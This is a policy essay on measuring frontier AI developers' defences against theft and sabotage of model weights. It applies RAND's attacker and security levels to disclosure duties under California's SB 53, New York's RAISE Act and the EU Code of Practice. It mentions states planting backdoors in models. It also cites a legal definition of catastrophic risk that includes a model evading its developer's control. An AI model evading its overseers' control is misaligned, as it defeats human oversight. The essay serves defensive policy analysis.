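# Using AI transparency laws and codes to measure the security of frontier AI developers

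## What the security gap is and what measuring it requires

AI transparency laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to publish, or report to a government, how they manage the dangers of those models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, which are firms that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws place their main duties on large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. In the European Union, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is voluntary, and firms that sign it use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under all three, firms describe how they guard their models against theft, among other things. These documents do not measure security, but they are among the best starting points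 for an outsider who wants to know whether a developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service and whether it spends enough on that defense.

### Model weights and who wants them

A model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, most need protection. For a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organization RAND, focuses on them because they combine everything expensive about a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing time, reportedly worth $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those expenses and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and hardware to run it on, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A developer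 can't recall a stolen copy, and when RAND wrote, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

A state has several uses for a stolen copy of a model. Whoever holds the weights can strip out the developer's safety training and use the model for any purpose, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights. The larger benefit may be faster AI research, because once models do much of that research, a stolen one helps to build its successors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names a developer close to fully automating its research as a primary case for the strongest protection. Sabotage is another motive, and even a state that had caught up with its rival could gain by corrupting the rival's models or training data when the rival could not make up the lost weeks. The most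 attractive targets may be models the public has never seen, since developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before release (Acharya and Delaney, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*).

It is easier to find evidence that someone wants a frontier model's abilities than evidence that they have stolen its weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of extracting the abilities of American models across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It copies a model's behavior without taking its weights, so the advisory doesn't prove that anyone has stolen weights.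 But it does suggest that well-funded actors will go to considerable trouble to get the abilities that the weights contain.

Developers have their own reasons to protect such property, but an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives two reasons they may still spend less on security than society would want. First, much of the damage from a compromise falls on other people. For example, if a foreign intelligence service plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't fall. Second, a firm that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. These are reasons to expect a shortfall and therefore to measure it, but they don't establish how large it is or that every firm has one.

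### RAND's scale of attackers and protections

Whether security is sufficient depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, with rough ceilings on the team, time and budget for a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it, and each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, uses the same definitions.

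| Attacker class | Team | Time | Budget | Level | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
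| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | SL3 | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat program |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it |
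| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

Budgets describe some of these classes poorly. The insider in OC3 has far less money than a criminal syndicate but already has a badge and a login. An OC4 operation can draw on legal cover and intercepted communications, and an OC5 operation on access that a state has built up over decades. RAND also warns against estimating an attack's cost from the cost of developing its tools, because a state service develops them once and uses them many times. The top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which in effect makes them routine state espionage, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

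Each level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition describes an outcome. An SL4 system can likely thwart most OC4 operations, while the wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The benchmark lists the minimum controls that experts would expect to find in such a system. To draw up these lists, RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, government and the security industry and catalogued 38 ways an attacker could get model weights. RAND and the experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it addresses.

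The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A firm could therefore have every control on the SL4 list in place, and competent people would still disagree about whether it had reached the SL4 outcome.

Another difficulty with SL5 is that RAND judged it impossible to achieve in 2024. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, and it assumes the same attacker as RAND, with 1,000 people and $1 billion. The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves," each confined to a single building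 and running only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. A physical limit on the bandwidth out of each enclave is meant to prevent theft even if everything else fails. The limit works because weight files are so large. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to transfer.

Such a cap also hinders legitimate work. Training across several sites might require moving data on encrypted physical media, and the drafters are unsure whether such training would be feasible at all. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. This first version concentrates on items that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many other necessary controls to later revisions. So no one yet has a complete checklist for certifying a developer at SL5.

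Algorithmic secrets, the techniques and know-how behind a model, can matter as much as its weights, because they help a rival who steals them build many models, not just run one. They are also harder to protect. Some take only a few lines of code or a few sentences to convey, and they are spread across documents, chat channels and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate scale for them, ISL1 to ISL5, which uses the same five attackers but relies much more on dividing knowledge among staff. A firm might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets, so any stated level needs to specify the asset. From here on, levels refer to weights.

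### From spending to protection

An outsider might try to measure inputs, controls or resistance. Inputs are money and staff, which have convenient units and seem to be the natural measure of underinvestment. Controls are the protections a firm has in place, such as hardware keys, isolated servers or background checks, and RAND's benchmarks consist of them. Resistance is how well the firm withstands a capable attacker. It is the outcome people care about and the hardest of the three to observe.

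Security spending, controls and actual protection are only loosely linked. A control can exist on paper and fail in practice. For example, RAND's catalog of attacks includes misconfigured systems and forgotten copies of the data. Spending is linked even more loosely to protection because, as RAND stresses, extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another.

Suppose two developers each spend $200 million a year on security. The first puts nearly all of it into network defense, and would stop an OC4 team coming in over the internet. But it lets hundreds of researchers copy the weights freely, so on the insider route it stops nothing above OC2. The second spreads its money over networks, staff and buildings and stops OC3 attackers on every route. The first firm is at level 2 and the second at level 3, for the same outlay. The figures are invented, but the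 rule behind them is general. If a₁, a₂, … aₙ are the highest attacker classes that a firm can stop on each route to the weights, then

achieved level = min(a₁, a₂, … aₙ).

The rule applies only if each score covers a whole attack route. Attackers chain several steps, and a late barrier such as a bandwidth cap may stop them after they have passed the earlier ones.

A successful break-in proves that a defense failed against an attacker of that class, but a year without known break-ins is only weak evidence of resistance. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A successful test may also involve the wrong asset. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), a forum post, recounts how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee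 accounts. The break-in is evidence of a weakness in the company's defenses, but it does not establish that the same route led to the model weights.

### The gap and the five things a measurement needs

The security gap is the difference between the protection a developer needs against a named attacker and the protection it has:

security gap = required level − achieved level.

A developer at SL3 that ought to withstand OC4 attackers has a gap of one level. If it ought to withstand OC5 attackers, the gap is two levels. The levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, so a gap of two is not twice a gap of one. From OC1 to OC5, the attacker's budget grows by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100 at successive steps. SL4 requires demanding but known measures, while SL5 requires some that still need to be developed. The cost of closing the gap, called the spending gap, therefore needs a separate estimate.

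Putting a value on the gap takes five things:

1. A common scale, so that "level 3" means the same at two firms, or at one firm in two different years. RAND's is the obvious candidate because most public discussion already uses it. Even so, some authors tighten its definitions for their own purposes.
2. A stated attacker. "Industry-leading security" names nobody, and no evidence could refute it. A firm that says it defends against organized criminals but not against foreign intelligence services has given outsiders something to test. The EU Code has signatories state such an attacker in what it calls a Security Goal.
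3. A required level. On RAND's scale this follows from the attacker, but only once someone has decided that the attacker must fail, and for which models. RAND leaves that decision to others.
4. An achieved level, which has to cover every route to the weights and rest on controls that work, not on budgets or plans.
5. Independent checking by someone who has access and does not depend on the answer. Without it, the achieved level is the firm's opinion of itself.

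The third item is harder to settle than it seems because the standards differ. When IFP published its essay, Google DeepMind's plan called for only SL2 on models that substantially increase the ability to cause a mass-casualty event. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the riskiest models in internal use need protection against at least OC4 attackers, and the SL5 Task Force has SL5 in mind for automated AI research. A firm at SL3 would have no gap by the first standard, a gap of one level by the second and a gap of two by the third, so anyone who reports a gap also has to state the standard used.

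### Three outsiders with different views

Some outsiders can obtain more of the five items than others. The public has what firms publish, mainly the frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports that the two state laws require, and what journalists and security researchers uncover. Regulators receive more. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, a Model Report on each model's risks and protections, and the two American states receive reports of critical safety incidents. If the contract allows it, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement may see still more, including network diagrams, access lists and the results of earlier tests, and perhaps try to break in.

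Companies sometimes have good reason to keep security details secret. A precise account of a firm's defenses would help attackers, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share. Whether an outsider can measure the gap therefore depends on who the outsider is. An auditor could establish a firm's security level in a few weeks, while the regulator may still have to guess at it and the public may have only rumors.

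### Where developers seem to stand

The public estimates come from people with quite different kinds of access. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for December 2024 and thought that Google might be at level 3. The limiting factor was insider access. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a firm could interact with the weights in their daily work, which leaves the weights exposed to insiders however good the other defenses are. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted that number in the low tens. Anonymous polls of security professionals informed parts of the forecast. Dean's test for reaching a level is stricter than RAND's wording, since it requires a 95 percent chance of holding off the attacker that the level is meant to stop for two months.

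Thiergart gave a slightly higher estimate in May 2025, saying that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting to SL3, a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that nobody states such levels publicly. It deserves some weight because Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and deals with these companies' security staff, but that role also gives Thiergart a professional interest in concluding that much remains to be done.

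A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies broadly at SL3, partly on the basis of documents they had released. Anthropic had by then described two SL4-type measures, allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data, though it enforced the data limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The same essay lists lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, including a contractor's access that let unauthorized users reach the Mythos Preview model, and treats them as signs of a low baseline. A firm may have some SL4 controls and still fall short of SL3 on another route, and under the minimum rule its weakest route determines its level.

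The newest figures come from a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarizes the same report as placing both below it. The discrepancy matters because a firm at level 3 is one level short against OC4 attackers, while a firm that has not quite reached level 3 is two levels short.

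Nobody in this group puts any developer at a full SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 task force, describes current best practice at frontier developers as falling short of SL5 in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. These estimates put the leading firms one or two levels short of withstanding routine state espionage, and two or three short of withstanding a top-priority operation. It is fairly clear that security falls short, but not by how much. The estimates share RAND's vocabulary and probably some of the same informants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. The December reviews come closest to meeting the five requirements, since they apply a common scale to named firms. However, the public has only a second-hand account of a rating, without the route-by-route findings needed to check it.

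## What California and New York require firms to publish about cybersecurity

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both require large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework covering the same ten topics, one of which directly concerns cybersecurity. On that topic, a firm must describe its practices, but it doesn't have to meet a minimum standard or show how well the practices work. A few other duties indirectly produce information about security, and New York's regulator can ask for more than California's can.

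### Which firms and which risks the laws cover

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), measures a firm's size by its revenue in the preceding calendar year. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing could therefore train a frontier model without having to publish anything about how it guards the weights. It would still have to publish a short transparency report at launch and report critical safety incidents to the state. Such a laboratory could be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, which have no reason to care about its revenue.

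The computing threshold leaves a smaller gap in coverage. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10^26 operations, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training. But a developer can also distill its largest model into a compact one, which may stay under the threshold while keeping much of the larger model's ability. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Cooley. The amended version uses California's definition, which doesn't mention distillation.

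Both laws define a framework as a set of protocols for managing "catastrophic risk," which limits what a firm has to discuss. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the firm's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

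Some thefts fit this definition. If criminals copied a poorly stored model and used it to build a biological weapon, the developer's storage of the model would have contributed to the deaths. A theft that speeds up a foreign state's AI research probably doesn't fit, because it might not hurt anyone, and the developer's loss, however large, comes from the theft rather than from anything the model did. Yet faster research may be a state's main reason to steal weights. A firm could therefore analyze catastrophic risk thoroughly in its framework without discussing the attack that most concerns national security officials.

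### The one item on cybersecurity

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics. Four concern finding and reducing catastrophic risk: how the firm sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, reviews those mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and manages the risks of internal use. Five more cover standards, outside assessors, updates to the framework, incident response and internal governance. The remaining topic, item 7, is how the firm protects "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized "modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties."

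This wording has some strengths. "Modification" covers sabotage as well as theft, so a firm should explain how it would stop someone from planting a backdoor in a model. "Internal or external" means that the firm must address threats from its own staff as well as from outside hackers. The item also isn't limited to thefts that would end in a catastrophe, which partly makes up for the narrow definition of risk. Finally, it covers practices, which are closer to protection than a budget would be.

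But the item covers only weights, so a firm doesn't have to explain how it protects algorithmic secrets or training data. The item also sets no minimum standard. A firm doesn't have to say which attackers it expects to stop, rate its security on RAND's scale or any other, or publish any test results. It can leave out how many people have access to the weights, how many security staff it has and what it spends on them.

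Suppose a framework said, "We limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, encrypt the weights in storage and monitor their movement." This sentence names practices that apply to insiders and outsiders, and it would plausibly satisfy item 7. But it could describe a firm at almost any level on RAND's scale. Access logs are an SL1 control that a firm at SL4 also keeps. "Staff who need it" could mean 20 people or the 1,000 or so that Dean assumed for a leading developer. The sentence doesn't specify whether the weights also stay encrypted while a chip works on them, which RAND lists as an SL4 control. An outsider with no other information couldn't tell whether the firm's security gap was zero or three levels.

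The law also gives firms a reason to be vague. A large developer must comply with its own framework or risk a civil penalty. If it promises that no more than 50 people can copy the weights, it breaks the law when a fifty-first gets access, whereas it's hard to imagine what would breach a promise of "appropriate access controls." Some firms may still be specific because customers and legislators also read these documents, but they then take on a legal risk that vaguer competitors avoid.

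The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the opening findings of SB 53. Reporting on security is mandatory, but the law has no template or unit of measurement for item 7, so each firm decides what to describe and in what terms. There are reasons to leave this open, since a statutory list of controls would age quickly and a detailed public account of every firm's defenses would help attackers. But lawmakers could have required each firm to name the class of attacker it plans for. That requirement would not go out of date or help attackers much.

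### Two readings of "unreleased"

The legislature defined "deploy" and "model weight" but not "unreleased". The omission matters because developers usually sell access to a frontier model through an interface and keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud providers control, so the public can use the model without ever having its weights.

On a narrow reading, "unreleased" describes the model, so item 7 stops applying once customers can use it. The law's wording gives this reading some support. When a firm deploys a model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's "release date," so a deployed model has presumably been released. Item 7 would then cover only models that are still in development or that the firm keeps for itself.

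On a broad reading, "unreleased" describes the weights, which remain unreleased until the firm publishes them for anyone to download, even if the model already has many customers. The grammar supports this reading, since the adjective stands directly before "model weights." The choice of word also supports it. The legislature already had the term "deploy," which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. That definition covers both a model behind an interface and a model that anyone can download, so drafters who wanted to separate the two needed a different term. The broad reading also fits the item's purpose, because guarding weights against transfer makes little sense once anyone can download them, while a firm has good reason to guard the weights behind a popular product. Finally, the act directs courts to construe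 it liberally to carry out its purposes.

Suppose a firm finishes a model in January, uses it internally until May and then sells access through an interface. Both readings cover the months from January to May, which is useful because internal models may be the ones a foreign state wants most. From May on, however, the narrow reading lets the firm omit the same weights from its framework, probably just as it copies them onto many more servers to handle customers' requests. A thief would still get the same file in June as in April. A firm that took the narrow reading could truthfully describe a well-isolated research cluster and leave out the network that serves the public.

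A firm's achieved security level is that of its weakest route to the weights, and a framework on the narrow reading may omit that route. Anyone who infers the level from such a framework as if it covered the whole firm will tend to overestimate the firm's security, and so underestimate the gap. The broad reading leaves out much less, because it excludes only models with published weights. Nobody needs to steal those weights, though an intruder could still tamper with the copies the developer runs.

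The broad reading is stronger, but a firm has an argument for the narrow one, and California has no quick way to settle the question. The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but that assignment doesn't include "unreleased." A court could decide, but only the attorney general can bring a civil case for penalties. New York's law uses the same phrase, and its regulator can write rules, so an answer may come from there first. Until then, an outsider can check which models each framework says its security section covers. The ambiguity doesn't matter if a firm states that the section applies to all its weights.

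### Other places where security facts may appear

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out California's publication duties. Several of them can lead firms to publish security information, but none guarantees that they will.

Item 1 covers how a firm incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices." The law leaves the choice of standards to the firm, but if a developer names a security standard it follows, an outsider can look up which controls the developer ought to have. However, consensus ends at about the level of security needed against states, as the disagreement among RAND's experts showed. A firm could therefore adopt everything its industry agrees on and still be unable to stop an OC4 operation.

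Items 2 and 3 can come close to stating a required level of security. Under them, a firm explains which capabilities it treats as dangerous and which mitigations it applies to models that have them, and one possible mitigation is protecting the weights. If a firm promises certain protections for any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, it has told the public what it thinks such a model needs, and outsiders can compare that with other people's standards. However, the law doesn't require the mitigation to be a security measure. A firm could instead train the model to refuse dangerous questions, which does nothing against a thief who removes that training.

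Under item 5, the firm describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. A firm that hires outside specialists to attack its network could report that here, but it doesn't have to hire them or publish what they find. A firm that pays biologists to test its model's knowledge of pathogens could answer item 5 in full even if no outsider had examined its servers.

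Developers publish the transparency report when they launch a new or substantially modified model, often as part of a longer document called a system card or model card. Every frontier developer has to list basic facts in it, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None of these entries is about security, which can come up only indirectly, in a final summary of "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework for that model. A firm should report there whether it provided any extra protection that its framework promises above some threshold, but a firm whose framework promises nothing specific has nothing to report.

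The transparency report also comes too late for some of the most important models. Firms must publish it only when they deploy a model, and giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A firm could use a powerful model internally for a year before it had to publish a report.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and has the office restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries may contain little about theft, because the requirement mentions only internal use, while the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists "storage" and "use" separately.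 A developer could argue that the danger of theft arises from storing the weights, and leave it out of the summary.

A large developer also has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This may be the most useful of the related duties, because it lets an outsider compare versions. For example, if a firm has promised to use hardware to limit outgoing data and decides to rely on software instead, it has to publish the change and its reason, so an outsider learns that the protection is weaker and why. But the duty applies only to changes in the framework itself, so a firm that promises only "appropriate controls" can remove a control without revising the document. Comparing versions therefore works best for firms whose frameworks were already specific.

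### Redaction and omission

A firm may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of the redaction and its justification, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A redaction of this kind can be informative. A developer might describe a physical limit on the data leaving its servers but black out the figure, explaining that the exact rate would help an attacker plan a theft. Readers would still learn that the limit exists, that the firm has set a number for it, and that a record of the number will be kept for five years. SL4 requires a hardware limit of this sort, so the redacted passage would be some evidence of the firm's security level. It wouldn't establish that the limit works or that the rest of the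 firm's security meets that level.

Most firms will seldom need to redact, however, because the rule applies only to information removed from a document, and item 7 requires them to include very little. The rule protects the secrets of firms that write detailed frameworks, but it does not make other firms write more. A second developer with the same limit on its servers could leave it out of its framework, and would then have nothing to redact, justify or, under this clause, retain. Readers could not tell from the frameworks that this developer had the limit and a third did not.

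The clause also gives no one a right to see the unredacted version. The five-year rule preserves that version as possible evidence, but this helps the state only once something has prompted it to investigate. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal entity. A firm that runs models for a national security agency may have agreed to keep its strongest protections secret, in which case its public framework could understate its security, whereas the narrow reading of "unreleased" leads to overstatement.

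### How New York's law differs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word, including the item on unreleased weights. However, New York requires a firm to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

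Lawyers have treated the change as minor. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the frameworks that the two states require as identical, and Cooley describes New York's requirements as copied from California's. They may be right, since the act doesn't say how much detail is enough. But courts usually try to give some effect to words that a legislature has added. These words are relevant to security because a firm can describe its approach to insider threats as a set of principles, but it would seem to need actual procedures to describe in detail how it handles them.

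New York's wording could also change how redaction works. If the law requires detail, a developer can't leave a major control out of its framework. It would have to describe the control, or redact the description and explain the redaction. The second developer in the example above would then look different from the third. This depends on a strict reading that New York's authorities have not tested, and a firm can always argue that it gave enough detail.

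New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit. A model that a firm trains and uses entirely in California could therefore fall outside the RAISE Act until launch, which would exclude some of the unreleased weights that item 7 is about. The act probably does cover the model if staff in a New York office use it.

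A large developer also has to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years or when the information materially changes. The statement gives the firm's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent. Ownership has some bearing on security, because a large foreign investor might seek influence or inside information. The listed contents don't include controls, security staff or budgets, but the statement also has to contain "all the information required by the office," so the regulator may be able to add security questions to the form.

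That regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT receives the confidential summaries on internal use and, unlike its Californian counterpart, must agree before a developer can send them less often than every three months. From 2028 it will also report each year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report can include any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it doesn't compromise a firm's cybersecurity, whereas California's equivalent covers only critical safety incidents. For example, DIGIT could use the report to publish an anonymous count of developers that plan for attacks by states.

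### What New York gave up in the amendment

The RAISE Act as first passed would have given outsiders more information about firms' security. It required a "safety and security protocol" instead of a framework. Cooley's summary lists the protocol's contents as protections against "critical harm," cybersecurity measures, testing procedures and the names of senior staff responsible for compliance. In that summary, the cybersecurity duty isn't limited to weights or to unreleased models. A firm that sold a model through an interface would have found it harder to leave that model's protection out of its protocol, so the uncertainty about "unreleased" seems to have entered New York's law with the Californian text.

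Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, saw many conceptual similarities between the protocol and the framework, with more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation in the framework. The larger loss was two provisions that let outsiders check the document, both of which bear directly on measurement. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's account, the original act required large developers to make unredacted protocols available to the state's homeland security division and its attorney general. Developers also had to hire an independent third party to audit their protocols every year, and to publish a redacted summary of the audit and send it to the homeland security division.

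The amended act still requires firms to retain redacted material for five years, but it drops the audit and the two agencies' access to unredacted protocols. Hochul objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism has some merit, because a duty to describe cybersecurity measures doesn't specify how strong they must be. But the amended wording is no more specific about security, and it removes the auditor who could have examined what a firm meant.

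An auditor who checks whether a firm follows its own protocol can pass a firm that promised little and kept its word. The audit alone would not have produced a common scale for comparing firms' security or a statement of which attacker that security was meant to stop. It would still have been a considerable improvement, because it would have put an independent person inside each large developer once a year, and the public otherwise depends on firms' own accounts.

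### What New York could still require by rule

Rules made under section 1429 of the amended act could restore some of what the amendment removed. The section authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the law, and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information about the aftermath of incidents and the transmission of frameworks to DIGIT, but the list is open-ended. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only to recognize federal incident-reporting rules as substitutes for the state's own.

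A rule requiring developers to name the attackers they defend against would fit section 1429 fairly well, since the rule concerns information. A rule defining "unreleased" to include every model whose weights the developer hasn't published would fit about as well. A rule requiring developers to reach SL4 would be much harder to justify, because the section covers reporting and publication but not required protections. A firm might challenge even a disclosure rule by arguing that a power to "consider" requirements is weaker than a power to impose them, but the general authority to adopt rules makes that argument hard to sustain.

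The department's work with financial firms suggests what it might ask for. It already enforces a cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and DWT says it has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Banks and insurers under its supervision assess their own cyber risks and report incidents. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the department has urged them to stay alert to new threats and has said the launch of powerful AI models can require them to update those assessments.

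DIGIT could ask the same of the firms that build the models. A proper risk assessment would have to consider who might try to steal the weights and how, so it would give the regulator a description of the attacker, which neither law now provides. DIGIT could also adopt the same trigger for updates. If the launch of a powerful model gives a bank reason to review its defenses, training one gives its developer at least as much reason, because the weights have just become more valuable to steal. The assessments would probably be confidential, so they would help the regulator estimate the gap, but not the public. DIGIT would also be relying on the firm's own analysis unless it had staff able to challenge it.

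By late 2026 the office was still getting started. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a local radio station's September report, says that Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was DIGIT's first full-time hire and that more would follow. It also says Hochul planned to explore ways to build on the act in the coming months. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened registration for large developers on November 10. The article describes the office's role in registration and incident reporting but mentions no proposed rule on security disclosures.

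Federal opposition may also limit how far the office goes. A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the White House has urged Congress to override such laws. DWT regards both states' statutes as prime targets. A demanding security rule might make New York's law a more likely target. But its focus on security could also help to defend it, because the federal government has its own interest in keeping American models from foreign intelligence services.

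The table sets both laws, as they stand, against the five things that a measurement of the security gap needs.

| Requirement | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Common scale | No. Each firm describes its security in its own terms. | No, though DIGIT could try to prescribe one by rule. |
| Stated attacker | No. The text mentions only "internal or external parties." | No. The wording is the same. |
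| Required level | Only if a firm ties security measures to its own capability thresholds. | Only on the same condition. |
| Achieved level | In small part. Firms describe practices for unreleased weights, without ratings or test results. | In small part. Firms describe the same practices "in detail." |
| Independent checking | No. Firms describe how they use third parties but need not have one examine their security. | No. The amendment removed the annual audit. |

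## What the EU Code of Practice requires firms to tell regulators and the public

The EU's AI Act goes further than the California and New York laws, which require large developers to describe their security but not to meet any particular standard. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to give each model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The EU Code turns that duty into specific commitments. A signatory names the attackers it plans to stop, adopts a list of controls and explains to the AI Office how those controls meet that goal. It can comply without planning for remote attacks by foreign intelligence services. The public gets at most a summary of what the signatory gives the AI Office.

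### The duty and the Code's legal standing

Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies, a tenth of the American states' threshold. It has no revenue test, so the duty also applies to a well-funded developer with few customers once it places a model on the EU market. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, includes their statement in its online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

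The act doesn't define "adequate," but the Code supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than firms that prove compliance in other ways.

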